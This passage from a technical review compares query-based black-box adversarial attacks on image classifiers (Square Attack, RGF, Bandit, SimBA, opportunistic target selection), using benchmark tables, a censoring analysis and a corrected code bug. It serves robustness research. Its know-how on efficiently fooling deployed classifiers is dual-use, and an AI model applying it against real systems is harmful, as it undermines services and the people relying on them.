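| Inception-v3 | learned | 10.2% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The learned schedule is much better at small budgets, but the fixed one is slightly better on Inception-v3 from 2,500 queries onward. In targeted attacks, where the runs are longer, the learned schedule remains better. After 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, the attack fails on 12.1% of images with the learned schedule and 34.4% with the fixed one.

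Each column is a separate attack, because the fixed schedule for square size scales with the query budget. After 400 queries, the squares are 3 pixels wide in a 500-query run and 18 pixels wide in a 10,000-query run. The attacker therefore has to choose the budget in advance, and stopping a long run early gives a different result from planning a short one.

Stopping a 10,000-query run after 1,000 queries may work better than planning for 1,000 from the start. With a planned budget of 1,000, the fixed schedule failed on 6.6% of the images that ResNet-50 initially classified correctly. If a 10,000-query run had left as many unsolved after its first 1,000 queries, those images alone would have contributed at least 66 queries to the mean of 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues report, leaving at most 7 for the other 93%. The schedule compressed to 1,000 queries probably shrinks its squares too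 soon.

### Does the argument carry over to vision transformers?

The filter argument depends on the target using small filters on adjacent pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three networks with dilated filters, which have gaps between the pixels they cover. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 48 to 86 queries depending on the network, so it does not need a close match between the square and the filter.

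Vision transformers depart further from the assumption. ViT-B/16, a common one, cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, applies the same weights to each patch, and then relates the patches to one another without convolutions. A randomly placed 50-pixel square covers about five whole patches on average, a 25-pixel square covers 0.4, and squares narrower than 16 pixels cover none. Under the standard schedule, squares rarely contain a whole patch after query 200 and never do after query 1,000. The filter argument is therefore a weak reason to prefer squares for most of a long run.

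Square Attack nevertheless works on ViT-B/16. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach tested it on 1,000 images with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000:

| Classifier | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |

The means are similar, but the median on the transformer is more than three times as high. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach attribute this to the striped start, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to it. The explanation fits the ResNet-50 tests, where replacing the stripes with a random start more than doubled the median and affected the mean less. But Krone and colleagues did not try another start on ViT-B/16, and the two classifiers differ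 in many other ways.

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found that vision transformers tend to rely more than convolutional networks on low frequencies, meaning patterns that change gradually across the image. This may explain a weaker start, because one-pixel stripes are nearly the opposite of this. They also trained small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. The perturbations that fooled the transformer consisted of square patches, probably because the network divides the image into square patches. Squares may therefore suit transformers for a reason unrelated to filters, although this was a toy task with one image per class.

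Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, also found that the attack can succeed against a classifier that is not convolutional. With a smaller radius of 8/255 and 100 images per classifier, it succeeded on every image for ViT-B/16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but on only 81% for ResNet-50. They had replaced the attack's usual margin loss with a different loss, which lowered its success rate on ResNet-50, so this result does not show that ResNet-50 is inherently harder to attack.

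If the patch grid matters, squares aligned with it might do better than randomly placed ones. The closest evidence comes from a label-only attack. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a search in 16 × 16 blocks that match the patches. This search did better than the methods it was based on against a vision transformer, but worse on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. A direct test for Square Attack would repeat the ResNet-50 comparisons on ViT-B/16, once with a random start and once with squares aligned to the patch grid.

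## Head-to-head tests on undefended image classifiers

Two papers from 2019 compare these attacks on undefended image classifiers. Cheng and colleagues compared RGF with the Bandit attack, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with it. The Bandit attack usually had the lower success rate in both papers. Whether it also needed more queries than RGF depends on how one counts failed runs.

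### RGF against the Bandit attack

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10,000 queries each. Their l2 radius was √(0.001·D), where D is the number of colour values, and their l-infinity radius was 0.05. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful runs.

| Norm | Classifier | Plain RGF | Bandit with tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
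| l2 | Inception-v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 97.2%, 874 |
| l2 | VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 94.9%, 278 |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 96.8%, 512 |
| l-infinity | Inception-v3 | 94.4%, 1,565 | 94.7%, 1,099 |
| l-infinity | VGG-16 | 98.8%, 1,064 | 95.1%, 288 |
| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 99.4%, 990 | 96.5%, 651 |

RGF succeeded more often than the Bandit attack in five of the six tests, but the Bandit attack used fewer queries per success in all six. On VGG-16 under l2, for instance, RGF averaged 749 queries per success and the Bandit attack averaged 278, nearly two thirds fewer. But per 1,000 images, RGF failed on 2 and the Bandit attack on 51, so RGF succeeded on at least 49 images where the Bandit attack failed within the budget. The censored means, which count each failure as using the full budget, are almost equal, at 768 queries for RGF and 774 for the Bandit attack.

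The table also favours the Bandit attack in another way, because tiling helps it and plain RGF has no equivalent. Cheng and colleagues ran both attacks with and without this kind of restriction, which allows a like-for-like comparison. These are the censored means calculated from their results:

| Norm | Classifier | Plain RGF | Bandit, no tiling | RGF on a coarse grid | Bandit with tiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
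| l2 | Inception-v3 | 1,509 | 2,201 | 992 | 1,130 |
| l2 | VGG-16 | 768 | 1,149 | 372 | 774 |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 710 | 1,415 | 458 | 816 |
| l-infinity | Inception-v3 | 2,037 | 2,742 | 1,285 | 1,571 |
| l-infinity | VGG-16 | 1,171 | 1,169 | 502 | 764 |
| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 1,044 | 1,621 | 623 | 978 |

RGF is ahead of Bandit in five of the six tests and level in the other when both attacks search at full resolution. It is ahead in all six, by 12% to 52%, when both search a smaller space. One would expect the opposite from the analysis of carried estimates, in which keeping the old gradient estimate guaranteed more progress per query than starting again.

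The Bandit attack's settings may partly explain RGF's lead. Ilyas and colleagues tuned them on Inception-v3 with an l2 radius of 5. If Cheng and colleagues kept those settings, the Bandit attack was poorly tuned for their much larger l2 radius and for the other two classifiers. The results partly fit this explanation, because with tiling the gap between the attacks is smallest on Inception-v3 under both norms. But RGF still led on Inception-v3 under l-infinity, where Cheng and colleagues used the same radius as Ilyas and colleagues.

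### Square Attack against the Bandit attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their l-infinity radius was 0.05 and l2 radius was 5. Their VGG-16 used batch normalisation. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median queries over successful runs.

| Norm | Classifier | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Inception-v3 | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 0.3%, 197, 24 |
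| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 0.0%, 73, 11 |
| l-infinity | VGG-16 | 2.0%, 394, 36 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |
| l2 | Inception-v3 | 9.8%, 1,486, 660 | 7.1%, 1,100, 385 |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 6.8%, 939, 392 | 0.7%, 616, 170 |
| l2 | VGG-16 | 10.2%, 511, 196 | 0.8%, 377, 109 |

Square Attack did better on every measure in every test, though the size of its lead depends on which average is used. Under l-infinity, the Bandit attack's censored mean is about 6 times Square Attack's on Inception-v3 (1,264 queries against 226), 12 times on ResNet-50 and 19 times on VGG-16. Under l2, it is 1.3 times Square Attack's on Inception-v3 (2,320 against 1,732) and a little over 3 times on VGG-16.

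Square's smaller lead under l2 is consistent with its design, since each l2 proposal erases part of the existing perturbation and may undo progress from earlier queries.

Targeted attacks need far more queries, so Andriushchenko and colleagues raised the budget to 100,000 queries under l-infinity and 60,000 under l2. They attacked Inception-v3 and picked a wrong label at random as the target for each image.

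| Norm | Images | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1,000 | Bandit | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| l-infinity | 1,000 | Square | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| l2 | 200 | Bandit | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| l2 | 200 | Square | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Under l-infinity, Square Attack succeeded on every image and used less than a fifth as many queries as the Bandit attack. The Bandit figures in that test come from an earlier paper. Under l2, Square Attack failed more often than the Bandit attack. Its mean query count over successes was slightly lower, but if each failure counts as 60,000 queries, its mean is about 33,300, against about 30,200 for the Bandit attack.

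With only 200 images, the difference between 67 and 49 failures is close to the limit of what chance could produce. But the settings don't explain the difference, because Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a smaller starting window for Square Attack in the targeted l2 test and left the Bandit attack at its settings for untargeted attacks.

For targeted runs, they had also switched Square Attack's loss from the targeted margin to cross-entropy, which takes every class's score into account and rewards raising the target's probability. With the targeted margin, the highest-scoring class other than the target kept changing, and they suspected that successive changes to the image were cancelling each other out. Tariolle and Yger's 2026 paper studies a related drift between classes.

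### What the average over successes conceals

Square Attack's l2 results show how much an average can depend on which images it includes. Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared it with SimBA, which tries one direction at a time from a fixed list and keeps the change if it helps. On Inception-v3, SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. But SimBA's successes took a mean of 651 queries and Square Attack's took 1,100, so Square Attack looks much less efficient even though it succeeded on far more images.

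Andriushchenko and colleagues then recalculated the averages using only the images that Square Attack, SimBA and the Bandit attack had all solved:

| Classifier | Square, all its successes | Square, shared successes | SimBA, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,100 | 352 | 647 |
| ResNet-50 | 616 | 287 | 563 |
| VGG-16 | 377 | 217 | 421 |

On Inception-v3, the recalculation cut Square Attack's mean query count by two thirds and hardly changed SimBA's. SimBA had solved at most 64.5% of the images, so the recalculation excluded images that Square Attack had solved, amounting to at least 28.4% of the full set. If the Bandit attack and Square Attack both solved every image that SimBA did, Square Attack had used an average of about 2,800 queries on each of these excluded images. Across the three classifiers, on the images that all three attacks solved, Square Attack's mean query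 count was at least 1.5 times lower than either rival's, and its median was at least two times lower.

Averaging only over images that every attack fools makes the query counts comparable, but it leaves out the images on which the attacks differ most. The weakest attack also determines which images are included, so adding SimBA changes the comparison between Square Attack and the Bandit attack. The censored mean avoids both problems, but it depends on the query budget.

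### The error in the Bandit code

The untargeted Bandit figures in the Square Attack comparison are better than those Ilyas and colleagues first published, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in the released code. The classifiers had learned from standardised images, whose colour values are shifted and rescaled to a common mean and spread. The Bandit code skipped this step when it checked which images the classifier labelled correctly. It therefore attacked the images that the classifier labelled correctly when the input was wrongly scaled, a different set from the one it labels correctly in normal use.

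| Norm | Classifier | Bandit failure rate, as first published | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Inception-v3 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| l-infinity | VGG-16 | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| l2 | Inception-v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| l2 | VGG-16 | 17.2% | 10.2% |

Query counts also fell. Under l2, the mean went from 1,858 to 1,486 on Inception-v3, from 993 to 939 on ResNet-50 and from 594 to 511 on VGG-16. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the new test used 1,000 images and the original used 10,000, but the fall from 8.4% to 2.0% is much too large to be explained that way.

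The direction of the error makes sense because an image that the network still recognises on badly scaled input is probably one that it classifies with a large margin, and such images take more queries to attack. The faulty filter would then have given the Bandit attack harder images than other papers used to test rival attacks.

The correction also casts doubt on the original Bandit paper's finding that Bandit failed more often than NES on VGG-16 under l2 (17.2% against 11.6%). Bandit's corrected failure rate is 10.2%, but NES probably went through the same filter, so its rate would change too, and both attacks would have to be rerun to determine which fails less often. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests before the correction appeared, so their Bandit results may have the same problem. If so, their tables overstate RGF's advantage in success rate.

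Square Attack still leads in the untargeted tests after the correction, because Andriushchenko and colleagues ran them with the corrected code. The targeted l-infinity figures for the Bandit attack come from an earlier paper and may still contain the error. Comparing Square Attack's untargeted results with the originally published Bandit figures would overstate Square Attack's lead.

### Why the two sets of tests cannot be merged

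The l2 results for RGF and Square Attack are not directly comparable, even though both papers include the Bandit attack, because the two attacks were tested at different radii. On Inception-v3, RGF succeeded on 97.7% of images with a radius of 16.4, while Square Attack succeeded on 92.9% with a radius of only 5.

If an attack spread its perturbation evenly, each colour value would change by the radius divided by √D. That is 3.2% of the full range at Cheng and colleagues' radius and 1.0% at Andriushchenko and colleagues'. On Inception-v3, the Bandit attack's failure rate was 2.8% at the larger radius and 9.8% at the smaller. Its successful attacks took an average of 874 queries at the larger radius and 1,486 at the smaller.

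We can't use the Bandit results to convert one scale to the other either, because a smaller radius may not slow every attack by the same factor. It might slow RGF more or less than the Bandit attack, and neither paper tests this.

The l-infinity results are easier to compare across the two papers, because both used a radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their results for the Bandit attack also roughly agree. On ResNet-50, its success rate was 96.5% with a mean of 651 queries in one paper and 98.6% with a mean of 727 in the other. Small differences still mean little, because the papers used different samples of images and possibly different trained copies of each network. Square Attack's mean on ResNet-50 was 73 queries, compared with 990 for plain RGF and 595 for RGF on a coarse grid. The Bandit attack's mean differed by only about a tenth between the two set-ups, so differences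 in set-up cannot plausibly explain even the smaller of these gaps, which is a factor of eight.

Even l-infinity results are comparable only at the same radius. When Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the radius from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016), Square Attack's failure rate on Inception-v3 rose from 0.3% to 5.4% and its mean query count from 197 to 1,013. Those figures resemble the Bandit attack's at 0.05, although Square Attack easily beat Bandit when both used that radius.

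### All three attacks under one protocol

Ma and colleagues compared SWITCH, their own surrogate-guided attack, with RGF, the Bandit attack and Square Attack on the same 1,000 images from each of three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. The l-infinity radius was 8/255 (about 0.031), and the l2 radius was 1 on the two CIFAR datasets and 2 on TinyImageNet. If the change is spread evenly across the image, both l2 radii allow 1.8% per colour value, which is between the figures for the two earlier papers.

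They tested four classifiers on each CIFAR dataset and three on TinyImageNet, for a total of 11 tests for each kind of attack. Their main tables average query counts over successes only, but their supplement also gives averages that count each failure as 10,000 queries. The next table shows in how many tests each of the three attacks had the lowest average with failures included.

| Kind of attack | RGF | Bandit | Square |
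|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l-infinity | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Untargeted, l2 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Targeted, l2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each attack therefore outperforms the other two in at least one respect. The next table gives the success rate and censored mean for two of the classifiers, a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-101 on TinyImageNet.

| Kind of attack | Dataset | RGF | Bandit | Square |
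|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 1,309 | 99.4%, 667 | 99.9%, 412 |
| Untargeted, l-infinity | TinyImageNet | 85.3%, 3,251 | 94.1%, 2,224 | 99.4%, 454 |
| Untargeted, l2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.4%, 1,672 | 99.4%, 862 | 96.6%, 1,178 |
| Untargeted, l2 | TinyImageNet | 94.1%, 3,085 | 93.0%, 2,565 | 92.2%, 1,966 |
| Targeted, l2 | CIFAR-10 | 97.5%, 2,643 | 81.5%, 3,554 | 88.8%, 2,877 |
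| Targeted, l2 | TinyImageNet | 71.6%, 6,309 | 36.8%, 7,876 | 49.3%, 6,691 |

The untargeted l-infinity results agree with those on ImageNet. Square Attack used the fewest queries on every classifier, and neither of the other two attacks had a higher success rate on any of them.

The order changes under l2, where the Bandit attack beat Square Attack on all four CIFAR-10 classifiers and three of the four CIFAR-100 ones, while Square Attack stayed ahead on TinyImageNet. Image size may partly explain this. Ma and colleagues started Square Attack with windows covering 5% of the image, which makes them 7 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. By the published rule, these shrink to the l2 version's minimum of 3 pixels after only 200 queries, so the attack uses only its smallest windows for the remaining 98% of the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend starting at 10% under l2, which would delay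 that point to query 1,000. They found little difference between the two values on ImageNet, but a 224-pixel image leaves far more room for the windows to shrink.

Small images also help RGF. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, so an estimate from 50 probes has a cosine of about 0.127 with the gradient, nine times the figure for Inception-v3. But with failures included, RGF still used more queries than the Bandit attack in 21 of the 22 untargeted tests and tied with it in the other. Cheng and colleagues found that Bandit used more queries than RGF in most of their like-for-like tests on ImageNet, so neither seems to need fewer queries as a general rule for untargeted attacks.

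In targeted l2 attacks, RGF had the highest success rate on all 11 classifiers, tying with the Bandit attack on one. On a DenseNet-121 trained on TinyImageNet, Square Attack averaged 30% fewer queries per successful attack than RGF (2,595 versus 3,735), but it succeeded on only 70.1% of the images, compared with 87.6% for RGF. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, RGF has the lower average, at 4,512 queries versus 4,809 for Square Attack.

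The Bandit attack did worst in the long targeted runs, where it succeeded on only 37% of the images on both ResNeXt classifiers. Its running estimate may become outdated as a run goes on, but its settings may also have contributed, because Ma and colleagues list only one set of Bandit parameters per norm for all their tests. They also kept Square Attack's starting size at 5%, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had used 2% for targeted l2 attacks. Better settings for these two attacks might narrow RGF's lead.

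Whether the Bandit attack outperforms Square Attack also depends on the query budget. In the ImageNet test with 60,000 queries, the Bandit attack succeeded on more images than Square Attack. In Ma and colleagues' TinyImageNet tests with 10,000 queries, it succeeded on fewer for all three classifiers. These results need not conflict, because both attacks had medians above 15,000 queries in the ImageNet test, and a cut-off at 10,000 would have ended most of those runs before they succeeded.

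### Where later reruns agree

Several studies have repeated the untargeted l-infinity attack on Inception-v3 with a radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The spread of their results indicates how much the results depend on the choice of images, code and settings.

| Attack | Study | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Censored mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
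| Bandit | Cheng and colleagues (2019) | 5.3% | 1,099 | 1,571 |
| Bandit | Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019) | 3.4% | 957 | 1,264 |
| Bandit | Wang (2022) | 8.4% | 1,339 | 2,067 |
| Square | Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019) | 0.3% | 197 | 226 |
| Square | Wang (2022) | 0.4% | 218 | 257 |
| Square | Krone and colleagues (2026) | 0.4% | 221 | 260 |

The Bandit attack's failure rate varies by a factor of 2.5 between studies, while Square Attack's hardly changes. Square Attack is easier to reproduce because it has one main setting, compared with Bandit's five. The worst of the three Square results is still almost five times better than the best Bandit result by censored mean, so the ranking is not in doubt. Wang ran both attacks in the same study and found a gap at least as large as in the original comparison.

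Changing Square Attack's loss can remove this consistency. Tariolle and Yger's altered version succeeded on only 81% of the ResNet-50 images, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 99.7% with the usual margin loss at half the radius. The 2026 comparison by Chen, Cheng and colleagues isn't relevant to this ranking because its attacks don't search over pixels.

The broadest recent comparison is the 2025 version of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which covers 29 query-based attacks, including the Bandit attack, Square Attack and NES, but not plain RGF. In the summary for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Square Attack is the best random-search method and the fastest of them to reach a high success rate. Attacks that use surrogate models perform best overall. Among attacks that estimate gradients without a surrogate, the Bandit attack once led, but SignHunter is now the best. SignHunter works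 out the sign of the gradient for large blocks of the image, then for smaller ones.

SignHunter was also Square Attack's closest rival by mean queries in the 2019 ImageNet tests. It failed on at most 1.0% of images under l-infinity and needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. In Ma and colleagues' targeted l2 test on DenseNet-121, however, SignHunter succeeded on 85.3% of images with a censored mean of 3,731 queries, a lower mean than RGF, the Bandit attack or Square Attack had.

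Zheng and colleagues' benchmark used l-infinity radii from 1/255 to 32/255. At the smallest radius, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At the largest, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack on 100%, so success rates at that radius cannot separate the Bandit attack from Square Attack. Yet Cheng and colleagues' version of NES had succeeded on 87.5% to 95.6% of images at a radius of 0.05, which is less than half as large. A larger radius should make the attack easier, so the difference probably comes from the settings or the code. The benchmark's NES result is therefore a risky guide to how well RGF would have done.

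To compare how well classifiers resist attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean number of queries over successes by the success rate. This ratio penalises failures much less than the censored mean does. For the targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 above, it is about 4,260 for RGF and 3,700 for Square Attack, so Square Attack stays ahead, although RGF has the better censored mean. By this ratio, the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder targets than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. Inception-v3 was about as hard as the newer models for some attacks, including the Bandit attack, so the Bandit attack's weak results on Inception-v3 are partly due to the classifier.

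The choice of test images matters little if there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and the success rates and mean query counts barely changed from one set to the next. However, the number of queries varied widely between individual images, even within a single class, and some images resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries.

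## Records of individual runs: why attacks stop short of the threshold

Success rates show how many runs ended without a label change but not why. Fu and colleagues count a run as failed when the attack has used its last query and the margin is still positive. Such a failure can have several causes. An image is slow if a longer run of the same attack would succeed, and infeasible if no perturbation within the radius changes its label. A run is stuck if a working perturbation exists but the attack would not find it with more queries.

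On hard images, the margin usually falls gradually. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the perturbations after 10, 100 and 500 queries on ResNet-50 images that took Square Attack many queries, and a single square rarely lowered the margin by much. Whether the margin reaches zero within the query budget therefore depends mostly on how fast small reductions add up.

### How much margin a budget can remove

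A simplified model of RGF gives a rough answer. If the gradient of the margin stays the same throughout the run, the total change is about as well aligned with it as a single estimate made from all the run's probes at once. The single-step formula from earlier then gives a squared cosine of

N/(N + D − 1)

where N is the number of random directions probed in the whole run. The batch size q matters only through the one extra query per step that measures the current image. For Inception-v3, with D = 268,203, the cosine is about 0.06 after 1,000 directional queries and 0.19 after 10,000. On a grid with 7,500 unknowns it reaches about 0.76·A after 10,000, where A² is again the share of the gradient's squared length that the grid contains.

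A perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by ε times the gradient's length times this cosine. In the model, the attack therefore succeeds only if

starting margin < ε · ‖∇f‖ · √(N/(N + D − 1))

Dividing the starting margin by ‖∇f‖ gives the distance to the decision boundary. An image with a margin of 1.64 and a gradient of length 0.5 is 3.28 from the boundary, or 20% of Cheng and colleagues' radius of 16.4. The table rearranges the formula to give the number of directional queries needed at various distances. The last column uses an invented value, A = 0.5, which means that the grid contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length.

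| Distance to the boundary, as a share of the radius | Full resolution | Coarse grid, A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 670 | 76 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 310 |
| 20% | 11,200 | 1,430 |
| 40% | 51,000 | 13,300 |
| 60% | 151,000 | never |
| over 100% | never | never |

Within 10,000 directional queries, the full-resolution attack (plain RGF) succeeds up to a distance of 19% and the coarse-grid attack up to 38%. At 20%, plain RGF fails only because it needs more queries than the budget allows, and the coarse-grid attack succeeds easily. At 60%, the coarse grid makes the attack fail on an image that the full-resolution attack would solve with many more queries.

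The table assumes that the attacker picks a step length that brings the perturbation to the full radius as the run ends. Cheng and colleagues use a fixed step of 2, which reaches the radius after about 67 steps. After that, the projection shrinks all earlier progress by a little under 1% per step. In the model, this lowers the cosine after 10,000 queries only slightly, from 0.19 to about 0.18. But the cosine then levels off at about 0.21, so the attack would never succeed on an image at 30% of the radius, however long it ran. A step of 0.5 raises that limit to about 0.59, but the perturbation then needs more than 40,000 queries to reach the full radius.

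Real losses curve, which makes the model too optimistic in some respects and too pessimistic in others. It is too optimistic because earlier steps lose some of their value as the gradient turns. This effect is substantial, since Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients in NES runs.

Two other effects make it too pessimistic. The margin is the smallest of the gaps between the true class and each rival, so if a new rival takes the lead, the margin is lower than the first rival's gap. And if the attacker measures the margin in probabilities, it falls very slowly while the classifier is confident and faster as confidence drops. With two classes, the same small change in the underlying scores moves the margin more than eight times as much at 50% confidence as at 97%.

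The formula therefore can't reliably predict a particular run, but it explains why the radius matters so much. While the distance is a small fraction of the radius, the number of queries needed grows with the square of that fraction, so halving the radius roughly quadruples the number. The results for NES on Inception-v3 are consistent with this. NES failed on 34.4% of images at an l2 radius of 5 in Ilyas and colleagues' test and on 4.5% at a radius of 16.4 in Cheng and colleagues' test, although the tests also differed in other settings.

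### Class drift

Some attacks lower only the true class's probability instead of the margin, which can waste many queries. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes might give "cat" a probability of 0.60, the runner-up 0.10, and the remaining classes 0.30 in total. If all the probability that "cat" lost went to the runner-up, the label would change once "cat" fell below 0.35. If it were split among all the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, "cat" would have to fall below 0.20.

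Tariolle and Yger call this scattering "class drift". It affects SimBA in its usual form, which lowers the true class's probability. It also affects Square Attack if cross-entropy replaces its margin loss, because the attack then lowers the logarithm of that probability.

A little calculus shows how the two losses differ. Let z stand for the raw scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. For a small change to the image,

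change in log p(true) = (1 − p(true)) × [change in z(true) − weighted average change in the rivals' z]

where each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability. Cross-entropy thus measures the true class against the average rival, and the margin measures it against the strongest one. The two nearly agree when one rival holds most of the remaining probability. They disagree most when hundreds of classes share it, as on ImageNet.

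Tariolle and Yger's remedy, opportunistic target selection (OTS), starts with an ordinary untargeted attack. After a short initial phase, it selects the leading wrong class and tries to raise that class's probability for the rest of the run. Any wrong label still counts as success. Their study, a poster at the French machine-learning conference CAp in 2026, compares OTS with the plain attack and with an "oracle", which targets from the start the class that the plain attack reached in an earlier run with the same random seed.

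Each version ran on 100 ImageNet images per classifier with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, for 4,500 runs in all. SimBA and Square Attack were allowed 10,000 iterations and the Bandit attack 5,000. The table gives success rates in percent, in the order plain, OTS, oracle.

| Classifier | Bandit | Square, cross-entropy | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25, 24, 25 | 81, 94, 95 | 43, 70, 70 |
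| ViT-B/16 | 28, 24, 25 | 100, 100, 100 | 46, 52, 51 |
| VGG-16 | 49, 41, 43 | 100, 100, 100 | 84, 85, 89 |
| ResNet-18 | 37, 35, 33 | 100, 100, 100 | 85, 90, 93 |
| AlexNet | 47, 46, 47 | 100, 100, 100 | 77, 78, 78 |

Drift lowered success rates most on ResNet-50, where choosing a target early raised SimBA's success rate by 27 percentage points and Square Attack's by 13. These gains were significant in repeat tests with each of five random seeds. The benefit was small on the other four classifiers, where Square Attack already succeeded every time without an early target.

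Which class an attack targets matters far more than when it switches to that target. Switching anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations into a run made no significant difference. Targeting a random wrong class cut success on ResNet-50 to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. Targeting the class ranked second for the original image, with no exploration, did almost as well as OTS. SimBA's small steps barely change the class ranking, and its target after exploration was that second-ranked class in every run. Square Attack's larger changes alter the ranking more, and its target was the original second-ranked class in 64% of runs. Five iterations of exploration raised Square Attack's success rate from 96% to 99%.

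Tariolle and Yger then compared the losses directly, running Square Attack on ResNet-50 for up to 15,000 iterations:

| Loss and target | Success | Median iterations over successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no target | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, OTS | 98.0% | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 640 |
| Margin, no target | 98.7% | 366 |
| Margin, OTS | 98.7% | 396 |

The ordinary margin loss did as well as OTS, and adding OTS to it brought no improvement. This is good evidence for drift, because the margin loss already tracks the leading rival class at every query. The difference between 98.0% and 98.7% is not meaningful. A rate of 98.7% is impossible with 100 images but matches 74 successes out of 75, so the margin rows probably come from a smaller sample.

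Tariolle and Yger attribute the higher median query count with OTS to the additional hard images it solves. That can only be part of the reason, since the margin loss solved about the same share of images with a median of 366 queries. Committing to one class probably also slows the attack on some easier images, where another class would have overtaken the true class sooner.

They also measured the direction of SimBA's perturbations on ResNet-50. After 500 iterations, the plain attack's perturbation had a cosine of 0.17 with the oracle attack's, while the OTS perturbation had a cosine of 0.87. The success rates are better evidence than these cosines, because OTS and the oracle often target the same class with the same objective and random seed, which makes a high cosine close to automatic.

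For an attacker with score access, the simplest way to fix drift is to use the margin. The attacker can compute it from probabilities alone, up to rounding, because the difference between the logarithms of two classes' probabilities is exactly the difference between their raw scores. Tariolle and Yger's objection that the margin needs raw scores, which not every service returns, therefore doesn't apply to services that return probabilities.

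### Why targeted attacks need the other loss

The margin loss is advised for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues switched Square Attack to cross-entropy for targeted attacks, and Roith and colleagues use the same split.

An untargeted attack succeeds when any other class overtakes the true class, so it should concentrate on the highest-scoring rival and can switch if another takes the lead. A targeted attack needs its chosen class to overtake every other class. The targeted margin compares the chosen class only with the highest-scoring of the others, and lowering that class's score lets the next one take its place. Successive changes to the image can then cancel out, as Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected.

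In Square Attack, this cancelling cannot make the loss rise, because the attack rejects any square that doesn't lower it. But a later square that lowers one class's score can overwrite an earlier square that lowered another's. When several classes are nearly tied for the highest score, few squares lower all of them, so the attack rejects most of its proposals. Cross-entropy compares the target with all the other classes, weighted by probability. This averaging causes drift in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack it means a square can be accepted if it weakens several strong rivals and slightly strengthens another.

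### SimBA and the steps it cannot undo

SimBA can run out of untried directions even when following its loss moves the input toward misclassification. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a baseline that fits in 20 lines of code. SimBA tries mutually perpendicular directions in random order. For each, it adds a step of fixed length s, keeps the step if the true class's probability falls, and otherwise tries subtracting it. If neither helps, it moves to the next direction, and it never reuses one. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average.

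Because the steps are perpendicular, T accepted steps of size s give a perturbation of length exactly s·√T. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, the perturbation reaches an l2 radius of 5 after 625 accepted steps, or about 900 queries. Every accepted step after that takes it further outside the radius. A step that helped early on may do nothing once the image has changed, but it still counts toward the length, and the attack cannot undo it.

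When Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted success rate against queries on ImageNet, SimBA reached a plateau, while the Bandit attack and Square Attack kept improving up to the full budget. If they kept the step size of 0.2, SimBA could not have used roughly nine tenths of its 10,000 queries. That would explain why it failed 35.5% of the time on Inception-v3 but averaged only 651 queries when it succeeded.

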